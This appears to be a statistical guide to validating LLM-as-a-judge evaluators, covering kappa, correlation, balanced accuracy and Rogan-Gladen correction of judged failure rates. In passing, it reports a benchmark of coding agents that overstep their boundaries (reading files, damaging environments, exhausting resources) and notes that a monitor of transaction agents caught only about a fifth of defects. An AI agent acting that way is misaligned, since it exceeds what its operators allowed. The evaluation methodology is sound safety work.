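The treatment of ties probably also explains much of a result from Norman and colleagues. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench (pairs of answers with one objectively correct) and RewardBench (pairs of a chosen and a rejected response). On MT-Bench, each judge's exact match, another name for the agreement rate, was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than its kappa. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

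Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. They write that MT-Bench's three labels (first response better, second better, tie) are roughly equally common, so chance agreement is about one third and an exact match of 80 to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

This arithmetic is wrong. Kappa is the observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the smallest gap, had an exact match of 0.849 and a reported kappa of 0.511. That exact match would give a kappa of 0.77 if chance agreement were one third, and 0.70 if it were one half. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 0.69. With only two labels, the human and the judge would both have to favor the same position, each choosing it about 80% of the time, which is far from the balanced labels that Norman and colleagues describe.

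The likely cause is that exact match and kappa cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues state that exact match leaves out comparisons that the human called a tie. They do not say whether kappa does too, but they describe the MT-Bench labels as including ties, and the numbers are consistent with kappa counting them. If ties make up 24% of the human labels, as in Soumik's sample, a judge that never calls a tie and matches people on 84.9% of the remaining comparisons agrees with them on 64% of all comparisons. Chance agreement is then 38% and kappa is 0.43. If the judge also called a tie on about a fifth of the comparisons that people called ties, and on no others, its kappa would be 0.51.

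Soumik's results point the same way, because they keep ties in both figures. Five judges appear in both studies:

| Judge | Norman: exact match, no human ties | Norman: kappa | Soumik: agreement, with ties | Soumik: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.829 | 0.447 | 0.660 | 0.455 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.843 | 0.440 | 0.580 | 0.358 |
| GPT-4o | 0.832 | 0.451 | 0.650 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.650 | 0.440 |
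| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.825 | 0.437 | 0.635 | 0.416 |

The kappas nearly match for every judge except Claude Sonnet 4, but Soumik's agreement rates are 17 to 26 points lower. Within Soumik's study, agreement exceeds kappa by only 20 to 22 points. Norman and colleagues are right that 85% agreement on MT-Bench sounds better than it is, but the correction for chance seems to account for only a little over half of the gap they report, and the missing ties for most of the rest.

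In Norman and colleagues' results on JudgeBench, the overstatement was 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 38.5 points for Mixtral 8x22B. This contradicts their claim that its size depends on the benchmark and not the judge.

### Stable verdicts that depend on order

Norman and colleagues also had 17 of the judges grade the same comparisons three to five times. Like Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost perfectly consistent across repeats but still favoured one position. Its test-retest reliability was 0.988 and its position bias was 0.125. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first response wins.

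Qwen's position bias of 0.192 implies that one position won 69% of the time, but its share of changed verdicts rules this out. Qwen changed its verdict on only 18.9% of comparisons when the order changed. Even if every change favoured the same position, that position would win at most 59.5% of the time. Ties may account for the difference, since each one lowers the first response's share of wins without giving the second a win. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret, and it still shows that nearly one in five of Qwen's verdicts depended on the order of the responses. When the order stayed the same, its verdicts almost never changed.

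On real MT-Bench pairs, recording a tie whenever the verdict changed when the responses were swapped raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's tie rate from 4% to 13%, so the order of the responses affected some of its verdicts. Soumik reports a position bias of no more than 0.04 for all five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which seems to conflict with this result, but that test used pairs of identical responses, where a judge can call a tie.

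## What correlation coefficients and Cohen's kappa leave out

Once researchers have decided how to treat ties and abstentions, validating a yes/no judge produces four counts. Most papers then reduce these to one or two coefficients. Write TP for the failures that the judge flags, FN for the failures it misses, FP for the non-failures it flags and TN for the non-failures it passes (the letters stand for true and false positives and negatives). Rao and Callison-Burch give these formulas:

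| Coefficient | Formula |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FN)(FN + TN) + (TP + FP)(FP + TN)] |
| Phi | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FN)(FN + TN)(TP + FP)(FP + TN)] |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) |

### Five names for one correlation

Some papers report several correlation coefficients side by side. On yes/no data, the extra coefficients add no information, because Pearson's r, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau-b, phi and the Matthews correlation coefficient are always equal, provided that the judge and the humans each use both labels at least once.

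Phi, also called the Matthews coefficient, is Pearson's correlation applied to two yes/no variables. Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks, and it equals phi when every verdict is 0 or 1. All the zeros then share one average rank and all the ones share another, so ranking only shifts and stretches the values, which doesn't change the correlation.

Kendall's tau-b compares pairs of responses. The judge and the humans order a pair the same way when one response is a true positive and the other a true negative, which gives TP × TN pairs. They order it oppositely when one is a false positive and the other a false negative, which gives FP × FN pairs. Subtracting the second count from the first gives the numerator of phi, and the correction for tied pairs gives the denominator.

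Pearson's r, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau-b are equal on yes/no verdicts, so a paper that reports all three as 0.72 has reported the same result three times. On graded scores the coefficients differ, and reporting more than one can be informative.

Kappa is close to phi but not identical. Both divide TP × TN − FP × FN by a mean of the same two products, (TP + FN)(FN + TN) and (TP + FP)(FP + TN). Phi uses the geometric mean and kappa uses the arithmetic mean, which is larger unless the products are equal. The products are equal only when the judge flags as many responses as the humans do, so a positive kappa is lower than phi whenever the flag rates differ.

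Rao and Callison-Burch therefore read the gap between kappa and phi as a measure of how far the judge's flag rate is from the humans'. But the gap can be small even when the rates differ a lot. The judge described earlier found 5 of 10 failures among 100 responses, with no false alarms. It flagged half as many responses as it should have, yet its kappa is 0.64 and its phi is 0.69. The gap also doesn't show whether a judge flags too many responses or too few. A judge that flagged 10 of the 100 responses when only 5 were failures, and caught all 5, would have the same kappa and phi.

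### Two judges with the same kappa

Suppose two judges grade the same validation set of 500 failures and 500 non-failures. Judge A misses 80 failures and wrongly flags 20 non-failures. Judge B misses 20 failures and wrongly flags 80 non-failures.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged (TP) | 420 | 480 |
| Failures missed (FN) | 80 | 20 |
| Non-failures flagged (FP) | 20 | 80 |
| Non-failures passed (TN) | 480 | 420 |
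| Agreement rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Phi | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| F1 | 0.894 | 0.906 |
| Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Specificity | 0.96 | 0.84 |

If the failures are unsafe responses, judge A misses four times as many of them as judge B, and A underestimates the failure rate while B overestimates it. Agreement, kappa and phi are the same for both judges because swapping the two classes turns one judge's table into the other's, and these measures don't change when the classes are swapped.

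F1 differs slightly because it leaves out TN. Many combinations of misses and false alarms give an F1 of 0.894, so a reader who sees only one judge's F1 learns little about the mix of errors. F1 also stays the same if the two error counts are swapped while TP and TN stay fixed.

If a paper gives the size of the validation set and the agreement rate, readers need only the number of reference failures and the number of responses the judge flagged to reconstruct all four cells of the confusion matrix. For judge A, these two numbers are 500 and 440.

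### How kappa changes with prevalence

Kappa's correction for chance depends on how often the two raters use each label. When one label is very common, chance agreement is high and leaves little room above it. The judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity from the earlier example shows how much this matters:

| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 85% | 80.5% |
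| Chance agreement | 50% | 74% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Phi | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.32 |

The judge's error rates are the same in both columns, but on the verbal scale many papers use for kappa, its agreement with humans is "substantial" in the first column and "fair" in the second.

Statisticians described this effect in 1990, and researchers now call it the kappa paradox or prevalence paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a medical statistics paper, plots kappa against prevalence for pairs of raters with fixed sensitivity and specificity. In all of its scenarios, the paradox becomes noticeable once prevalence passes 60%.

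A judge's kappa depends on the mix of responses it is tested on. When failures are rare, researchers may have to build a validation set with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, and the judge's kappa will usually be much higher on that set than on the test set. Comparing kappas from two papers is risky for the same reason, even if both use the same judge and prompt.

### When a kappa near zero is a real warning

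Researchers who find high agreement and low kappa sometimes conclude that kappa is at fault. A case from 2026 shows why that can be a mistake. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked language models to write prediction code for settings such as child welfare and healthcare, and used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. One of its tasks was to decide whether the explanation in a response accurately described the code. One of the researchers labelled several samples by hand:

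| Sample | Agreement | Kappa | Share of inaccurate explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Claude models, child welfare | 86 of 90 (96%) | 0.84 | about 17% |
| Newer models, cases chosen to be hard | 43 of 45 (96%) | 0.65 | 4% or 9% |
| Newer models, main sample | 102 of 105 (97%) | 0.00 | 3% |

(The first two shares are inferred from the agreement and kappa, assuming that most explanations were accurate.)

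The main sample has the highest agreement but a kappa of zero. The judge called all 105 explanations accurate, including the three that were not, so its specificity was 100% and its sensitivity was 0%. A kappa of zero fairly describes this result, because verdicts that are always the same carry no information.

Three failures are too few to establish that the judge can't detect inaccurate explanations, though. A judge that catches half of them would miss all three one time in eight. Zhang and Coston report the direction of the errors next to the coefficients, so readers can see both the problem and how little evidence there is for it. The direction matters because they count a response as misleading partly based on this label, so a judge that misses inaccurate explanations will make their count of misleading responses too low.

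The hard cases are a real example of the problem that judges A and B illustrate. An agreement of 43 out of 45 and a kappa of 0.65 could come from a judge that caught two of four inaccurate explanations and raised no false alarms, or from one that caught the only two inaccurate explanations but wrongly flagged two accurate ones. The judge's sensitivity could therefore be 50% or 100%.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, reports kappas for a Gemini 3 Flash judge on four kinds of violation. The highest is 0.85, for violations involving file reading, and the two lowest are −0.01, for damage to the system environment, and −0.02, for exhausting resources. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the prevalence paradox, since agents rarely committed those two violations.

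The rarity of violations explains how agreement can be high when kappa is near zero, but it can't explain a negative kappa on its own. Kappa is negative only when the judge flags a smaller share of the true violations than of the other cases (FP × FN > TP × TN). Suppose that humans find one violation in 100 cases and the judge flags one different case. Agreement is 98% and kappa is −0.01. The judge missed the only violation, and one violation is too few to estimate how often it would miss others.

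### Other responses to the paradox

Some researchers supplement or replace kappa with other statistics. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the raw agreement rate alongside kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient, because some safety labels are almost always "no". The raw rate helps to distinguish judges that often disagree from judges whose kappa is low mainly because one label dominates.

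*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* omits kappa from its check on human labels because one label dominates its validation sets by design. It reports the agreement rate and two alternatives to kappa. One is PABAK (prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa), which for yes/no labels is twice the agreement rate minus one. The other is Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when one label dominates.

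PABAK and AC1 are reasonable choices for showing that annotators rarely disagree, but poor ones for validating a judge that must find rare failures. In the sample where Zhang and Coston's judge missed every inaccurate explanation, PABAK would be 0.94 and AC1 0.97. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* treats AC1's closeness to the observed agreement as prevalence changes as an advantage. For validating a judge it is a drawback, because a judge can get high agreement by always choosing the common label.

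Kappa's main advantage is that a judge that gives every item the same label scores zero, however high its agreement rate. Norman and colleagues recommend making a chance-corrected coefficient the main reported figure for similar reasons. How much kappa adds to the agreement rate depends on the labels. On RewardBench, where they randomised the position of the better response, each judge's kappa is within 0.05 of twice its agreement rate minus one, so kappa adds little there.

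Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested LLM judges on chatbot responses to people with psychosis. The judges answered seven yes/no questions about each of 64 responses, such as whether it validated the user's delusion, and "yes" always meant a safety problem. The researchers expected mostly "no" answers and preferred kappa to F1 because it handles such imbalance better. Against the consensus of two human raters, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56.

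F1 would also have been zero for a judge that always answered "no", as long as "yes" was the positive class. But F1 depends on which class is treated as positive. For Zhang and Coston's 105 explanations, it is 0 if "inaccurate" is the positive class and 0.99 if "accurate" is. Kappa is zero either way, so it is safer when a paper doesn't state which class is positive.

Kappa still doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors, which is what a safety evaluator most needs to know. When Reese and colleagues compared the majority vote of the three judges with the human raters, kappa was 0.97 on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether it embellished the delusion. The second figure shows that the vote was unreliable, but not whether the judges missed embellishments, which would make chatbots look safer than they are, or saw them where the human raters did not.

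### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, argue that researchers should choose judges by a different metric, balanced accuracy. They start from the task of comparing how often several models fail. For this they want a measure that doesn't change with the prevalence of failures in the validation set, doesn't depend on which class is called positive, and gives both classes equal weight.

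Agreement fails the first test, and F1 fails all of them. Collot and colleagues also reject kappa because it changes with prevalence and because it measures consistency between two raters. They argue that a judge's task is to match the truth, so correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. This argument is weaker when the reference labels come from people who disagree with each other.

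They choose Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or equivalently sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. J is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. For reporting, they prefer balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order on a more familiar scale.

J is useful because it determines how much of a true difference between two models appears in their judged failure rates, provided that the judge has the same error rates on both. If a model's true failure rate is x, the judge flags a share of its responses equal to sensitivity × x + false-positive rate × (1 − x). Since J is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, this share rises by 10 × J percentage points when x rises by 10 points. With a J of 0.6, a true difference of 10 points therefore appears as 6 points.

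Collot and colleagues tested the idea in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models with known failure rates. They checked how often choosing a judge by each measure led to the one that ranked the models best. Balanced accuracy led to the best judge in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 70.7% for the average of the two classes' F1 scores, 67.5% for the agreement rate and 61.7% for ordinary F1. In a further test, the ranking errors from choosing judges by agreement more than doubled as failures went from common to very rare.

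This is good evidence against choosing a judge by agreement or F1. It is weaker evidence for choosing by J instead of kappa or phi, because the simulation didn't include them. The simulation also drew sensitivity and the false-positive rate evenly from 0 to 1, so half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing. Researchers usually choose between judges that are much better than these and differ much less in performance.

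### What J and balanced accuracy hide

Judges A and B both have a J of 0.80 and a balanced accuracy of 0.90. On a validation set with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, J always equals kappa, so it can't distinguish between two judges with the same kappa.

On unbalanced sets J does give different answers, as in a real comparison that Collot and colleagues describe. Two judges, here called C and D, graded 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations:

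| | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Agreement rate | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Phi | 0.427 | 0.423 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Judged failure rate | 19.6% | 11.6% |

They conclude that judge C is better and that selecting by agreement or F1 would have led to the wrong choice. But which judge is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. Judge C catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation caught. Because there are 11 times as many non-violations as violations, balanced accuracy gives one missed violation the same weight as 11 false alarms. Agreement weights the two errors equally, and neither weighting is based on the purpose of the evaluation.

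Judge C might well suit a team that reviews every flagged response by hand, but a team that publishes the raw judged failure rate would do better with judge D, because judge C's rate is more than double the true rate of 8.3%.

J isn't always the best guide to ranking models either. Judged failure rates vary from sample to sample, and they vary more as the share of responses the judge flags rises toward one half. A judge with a higher J shows larger differences between models but may also add more noise. Phi accounts for both. It equals J times the standard deviation of the true labels divided by the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts. If two models have failure rates near the prevalence in the validation set, the judge with the higher phi can tell them apart with fewer responses. Judges C and D are practically tied on phi.

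In a second comparison by Collot and colleagues, the judge with the higher Youden's J is the weaker one. Out of 200 failures and 800 non-failures, one judge caught 50 failures and raised 20 false alarms, while the other caught 40 and raised none. Collot and colleagues prefer the first, whose J is 0.225 against 0.20. But its phi is 0.35 against 0.41, so telling apart two models with failure rates near 20% would take about a third more responses with the first judge than with the second.

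Phi changes with prevalence and doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives, but it sometimes avoids errors that kappa makes. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) shows that on some unbalanced data, a worse classifier gets a higher kappa but not a higher Matthews coefficient, which is the same as phi.

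J can also be imprecise even when the validation set is large. Its expected value doesn't depend on prevalence, but its margin of error does, because sensitivity is estimated only from the violations. With 83 violations, judge C's sensitivity of 76% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way, compared with about 2 points for its specificity.

Collot and colleagues accept much of this. They prefer a single number because one judge may have higher sensitivity and another higher specificity, which leaves the choice between them unclear. Yet they note that safety teams may put a high priority on catching violations, and they advise researchers to inspect the confusion matrix and the error rates for each class as well. When sensitivity and specificity favor different judges, choosing by a single number hides the trade-off the evaluator is making.

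### Why a correlation can't validate a cut-off

Many judges give scores, and the evaluation counts every response above a cut-off as a failure. Researchers often validate such a judge by correlating its scores with human ones. Suppose that people rate the harmfulness of 100 responses on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a failure, and that a judge's scores are always 15 points lower:

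| Responses | Human score | Judge's score | Human verdict | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 5 | Pass | Pass |
| 20 | 40 | 25 | Pass | Pass |
| 20 | 60 | 45 | Failure | Pass |
| 10 | 80 | 65 | Failure | Failure |

A constant offset in the judge's scores doesn't affect Pearson's, Spearman's or Kendall's coefficients, so all three are exactly 1. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well scores separate two classes across all possible cut-offs, would also be 1. But the judge misses 20 of the 30 failures, so the measured failure rate is 10% instead of 30%.

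Even without an offset, a correlation can be high when the verdicts near the cut-off are wrong. For example, a judge might correctly score 40 harmless responses at 10 and 40 very harmful ones at 90. Another 20 responses are borderline. People give half of them 45 and half 55, with the cut-off in between, and the judge reverses these scores. The correlation is 0.99 because the extreme responses dominate it, yet the judge gets every borderline verdict wrong and misses 20% of the failures. Its error rate would be higher on a model whose responses are mostly borderline.

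For ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Unlike a correlation, it falls when a judge's scores are consistently too low. But it still gives partial credit when a one-point error reverses the verdict.

A judge with an offset may be easy to repair. In the table's example, lowering the judge's cut-off from 50 to 35 would make every verdict correct. Collot and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off that gives the highest J, using labelled responses outside the validation set. If researchers tune the cut-off on the same responses they use to measure the judge, its error rates will look lower than they are.

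## From the judge's error rates to the true failure rate

Judges A and B have the same agreement rate, kappa and Youden's J, but they produce very different failure rates when failures are rare. Suppose each grades 10,000 responses, of which 200 (2%) are failures and 9,800 are not. Judge A, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 96%, flags 168 of the failures and 392 of the non-failures, so the reported failure rate is 5.6%. Judge B, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 84%, flags 192 failures and 1,568 non-failures, so the reported rate is 17.6%.

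The calculation works for any judge. The flagged responses consist of the failures that the judge catches and the non-failures that it wrongly flags. As shares of the whole test set, these add up to:

judged failure rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The last factor, 1 − specificity, is the false-positive rate. The two judges would report these failure rates for models of different quality:

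| True failure rate | Judge A reports | Judge B reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 16% |
| 2% | 5.6% | 17.6% |
| 10% | 12% | 24% |
| 20% | 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 44% | 56% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |

The main reason to publish class-conditional error rates is that judges with the same agreement rate can produce very different failure rates for the same model. An agreement rate of 90% on a balanced validation set means only that the false-negative and false-positive rates add up to 20%. For a model with a true failure rate of 2%, the measured rate would be 1.6% if all the judge's errors were false negatives and 21.6% if they were all false positives. Kappa doesn't narrow this range, because on a balanced set it can be calculated from the agreement rate alone.

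Readers have to work back from the reported failure rate to the true one. If the reported rate is 17.6% and the judge has 90% agreement, they can conclude only that the true rate is between 0% and 22%, even before allowing for sampling error. With judge B's two error rates, they could calculate that it is about 2%.

Apart from sampling noise, a model's measured failure rate also can't fall below the judge's false-positive rate, which is 4% for judge A and 16% for judge B. If developers cut a model's true failure rate from 2% to 0.5%, the rate measured with judge A would fall only from 5.6% to 4.4%.

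### Where the bias changes sign

Subtracting the true failure rate from the judged one leaves the bias:

bias = (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate − prevalence × false-negative rate

False alarms raise the judged failure rate and misses lower it. The two effects cancel when the true failure rate equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. This is 4 / (4 + 16), or 20%, for judge A and 80% for judge B. Each judge overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below that value and understates it when the true rate is above.

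Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and passes 90% of right ones. This judge overstates the failure rate of models that fail less than 25% of the time and understates it for models that fail more often, so differences between models look smaller than they are.

Some papers reassure readers by showing that the judge and the human annotators found similar failure rates in the validation set. This shows only that the judge's false positives and false negatives roughly cancel at that set's true failure rate. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity gets the failure rate of a balanced set exactly right, but would produce an estimate of 11.6% for a model that fails 2% of the time.

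Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out and hide many wrong verdicts on individual items. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether language models recommend products that exist in a shop's catalogue. Its judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other on the labelled sample, so the 24 errors moved the measured rate by only 4 points. The paper notes that this cancellation limits the error in the reported rate but doesn't make individual verdicts reliable.

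### Recovering the true rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment. Solving the formula above for prevalence produces what is now the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

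true failure rate = (judged failure rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.80 for both judges. The estimate is (5.6 − 4) / 0.80 = 2% for judge A and (17.6 − 16) / 0.80 = 2% for judge B. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes the estimator in this form, with failures as the positive class. Lee and colleagues (ICML 2026) write it for the share of correct answers, which gives the same result.

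They tested the correction on six chatbots' win rates in Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They repeatedly drew a random 10% of the human-labelled comparisons to estimate the judge's error rates and used the rest as a test set. The uncorrected win rates were biased for all six chatbots, and the correction reduced the bias in each case. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95 to 99% of the draws, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

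A published confusion matrix lets readers make this correction themselves. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) studies AI and human reviews of scientific papers, and uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments by different reviewers are similar. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then corrects the share of similar pairs among 65,704 that only the model had classified. If the model called 10% of some group similar, the corrected share would be 8.1%. Below 3.2%, the model's false-positive rate, the formula would give a negative number, which the study sets to zero.

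The correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the test set as on the validation set. The study of AI reviewers lists this assumption as a limitation.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

A corrected rate is less certain than the size of the test set suggests, because researchers estimate the judge's error rates from a much smaller number of labelled responses. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance formula from the 1978 paper. Write p for the judged failure rate, π for the corrected rate, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, n for the size of the test set, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of failures and non-failures in the validation set:

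variance = [p(1 − p)/n + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / J²

The three terms in the bracket come from the random choice of test responses, the estimate of sensitivity and the estimate of specificity. For judges A and B, with 10,000 test responses, a true failure rate of 2% and a validation set of 500 failures and 500 non-failures, they contribute:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
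| Share of variance from the test set | 7% | 5% |
| Share from sensitivity | under 1% | under 1% |
| Share from specificity | 93% | 95% |
| 95% margin of error | ±2.2 points | ±4.0 points |

The corrected failure rate depends mostly on the specificity estimate, because 98% of the responses are not failures. A one-point error in specificity shifts the corrected rate by about 1.2 points, while the same error in sensitivity shifts it by less than 0.03 points. A larger test set would hardly reduce the uncertainty. With an unlimited number of judged responses, judge A's margin would still be ±2.1 points.

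Researchers would usually treat judge A's verdicts as correct and report a failure rate of 5.6%, with a 95% margin of less than half a point. That interval excludes the true rate of 2%. The corrected interval is about five times as wide, but it contains the true rate.

An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how much the corrected rate can depend on a single label. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate of specificity came from 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. Without that one false positive, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%.

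When a judge makes no errors on one of the two classes, the plain formula treats that error rate as zero with no uncertainty, even if the class contains only ten responses. It can also produce intervals that extend below zero, as it does for both judges here. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the original interval is known to perform poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

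Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class of the validation set and making a similar change to the test set. They also shift the interval's centre slightly and cut off values below 0% or above 100%. Before the cut, the margins are ±2.2 points for judge A and ±4.1 points for judge B. The final intervals run from 0% to 4.0% for judge A and from 0% to 5.7% for judge B.

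### When hand labelling is better

Both judges needed 1,000 human labels for their validation set. If people had instead labelled 1,000 random responses from the model under test, without using a judge, the margin would have been ±0.9 points at a true failure rate of 2%. This is a much better estimate than 10,000 corrected verdicts from either judge provide. At a true failure rate of 50%, the corrected judge does better, with a margin of ±2.6 points against ±3.1 for the human labels alone.

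Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats hand labelling, assuming an unlimited test set, a random validation sample, and equal sensitivity and specificity. Both rates must be above about 85% when half of the responses are failures and, by their formula, above 98% when only 2% are. Few of the judges described so far come close to 98%.

To make better use of the labels, they also propose getting rough error rates from a small pilot sample and using them to decide how many more responses of each class people should label. For judge A at 2%, their rule would assign roughly 890 of the 1,000 labels to non-failures and 110 to failures. This reduces its margin from ±2.2 to ±1.7 points, and a similar split reduces judge B's from ±4.0 to ±3.1, but hand labelling still gives a smaller margin than either judge.

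Some evaluators don't need an estimate, only evidence that the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the bias formula to the limit instead of the result. If the limit is 5%, judge A should flag less than 8% of responses from an acceptable model, and judge B less than 20%. The paper then lowers these thresholds to allow for uncertainty about the judge. With the validation sets used here and a 5% risk of approving a model that is exactly at the limit, they become 6.6% for judge A and 17.4% for judge B.

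The model in the example fails 2% of the time and should pass. It passes with judge A, which flags 5.6%, but narrowly fails with judge B, which flags 17.6%. If the evaluators knew the error rates exactly, the thresholds would be 7.6% and 19.3%, and the model would pass with either judge. Feng and colleagues call this kind of loss the "oracle gap". The gap comes entirely from too few labels, so an evaluator could close most of it by labelling more non-failures.

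### When J is close to zero

The correction divides by J, so errors in its inputs change the corrected rate more when the judge is weak. At a true failure rate of 2%, a one-point error in specificity changes the corrected rate by 1.2 points if J is 0.80, 4.9 points if J is 0.20 and nearly 20 points if J is 0.05. If J is zero, the formula is undefined. The judge then flags failures and non-failures equally often, so the judged rate is the same whatever the true rate is.

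Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, provides an example from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Mistral Large read the reasoning in each response, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the right choice. On law questions answered by Gemma 3 12B, the judge caught only 28% of wrong answers and wrongly flagged 14% of right ones, for a J of 0.14. These are the estimated failure rates:

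| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 66.6% | |
| Judged failure rate | 27.7% | 24.8% to 30.6% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 98.1% | 62.2% to 100% |

The uncorrected figure is 39 points too low, and the corrected figure is 31 points too high. Given its measured error rates, the judge should have flagged about 23% of the test responses, but it flagged 27.7%. The correction divides that gap of less than five points by 0.14, which accounts for the whole overshoot. The corrected figure's wide interval at least shows readers how uncertain it is, whereas the uncorrected figure's interval is narrow and excludes the true rate.

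Even with a good judge, the correction can give impossible rates when one class has too few labels. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, point out that it often gives negative estimates in surveys of COVID-19 infection. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the corrected rates for Amazon products were a plausible 44 to 65%. For films, the validation set contained only three titles that weren't in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

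*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a judge monitoring AI agents that handle customer transactions caught about a fifth of known defect patterns. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true failure rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's exact sensitivity and specificity. The paper treats this range as a rough illustration because it measured sensitivity on defect patterns rather than single turns of conversation. On one of its datasets, the judge flagged nothing. Rescaling zero flags cannot recover the true rate, so finding no failures with a low-sensitivity judge is weak evidence that a system is safe.

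### Rebuilding a confusion matrix from partial figures

Papers that omit the confusion matrix sometimes give enough other figures to reconstruct it. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares four judges with human labels on 596 responses from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. For one of them, HarmBench's own classifier, which is a model fine-tuned to recognise harmful responses, Gao reports a precision of 0.835, a recall (also called sensitivity) of 0.974 and an accuracy of 0.901, but no counts.

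Accuracy gives the total number of errors, which is 9.9% of 596, or 59. Precision and recall show how these divide. For every true positive there are 1/0.835 − 1 = 0.198 false alarms and 1/0.974 − 1 = 0.027 misses, or 0.224 errors in all. Dividing 59 by 0.224 gives 263 true positives, and the other cells follow:

| | Classifier: harmful | Classifier: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: harmful** | 263 | 7 | 270 |
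| **People: not harmful** | 52 | 274 | 326 |
| **Total** | 315 | 281 | 596 |

The published figures have only three decimals, so a matrix with 264 true positives and 273 true negatives would also match them. Gao's results for the other judges show which matrix is correct, because those judges graded the same responses and their figures are possible only if people labelled exactly 270 of the responses harmful.

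Reconstructing the confusion matrix this way requires the size of the validation set and three figures, none of which can be calculated from the others. Gao also reports F1, but it adds no information because it is calculated from precision and recall. When failures are rare or the sample is large, many matrices may match the rounded figures, so reconstruction is a poor substitute for publishing the four counts.

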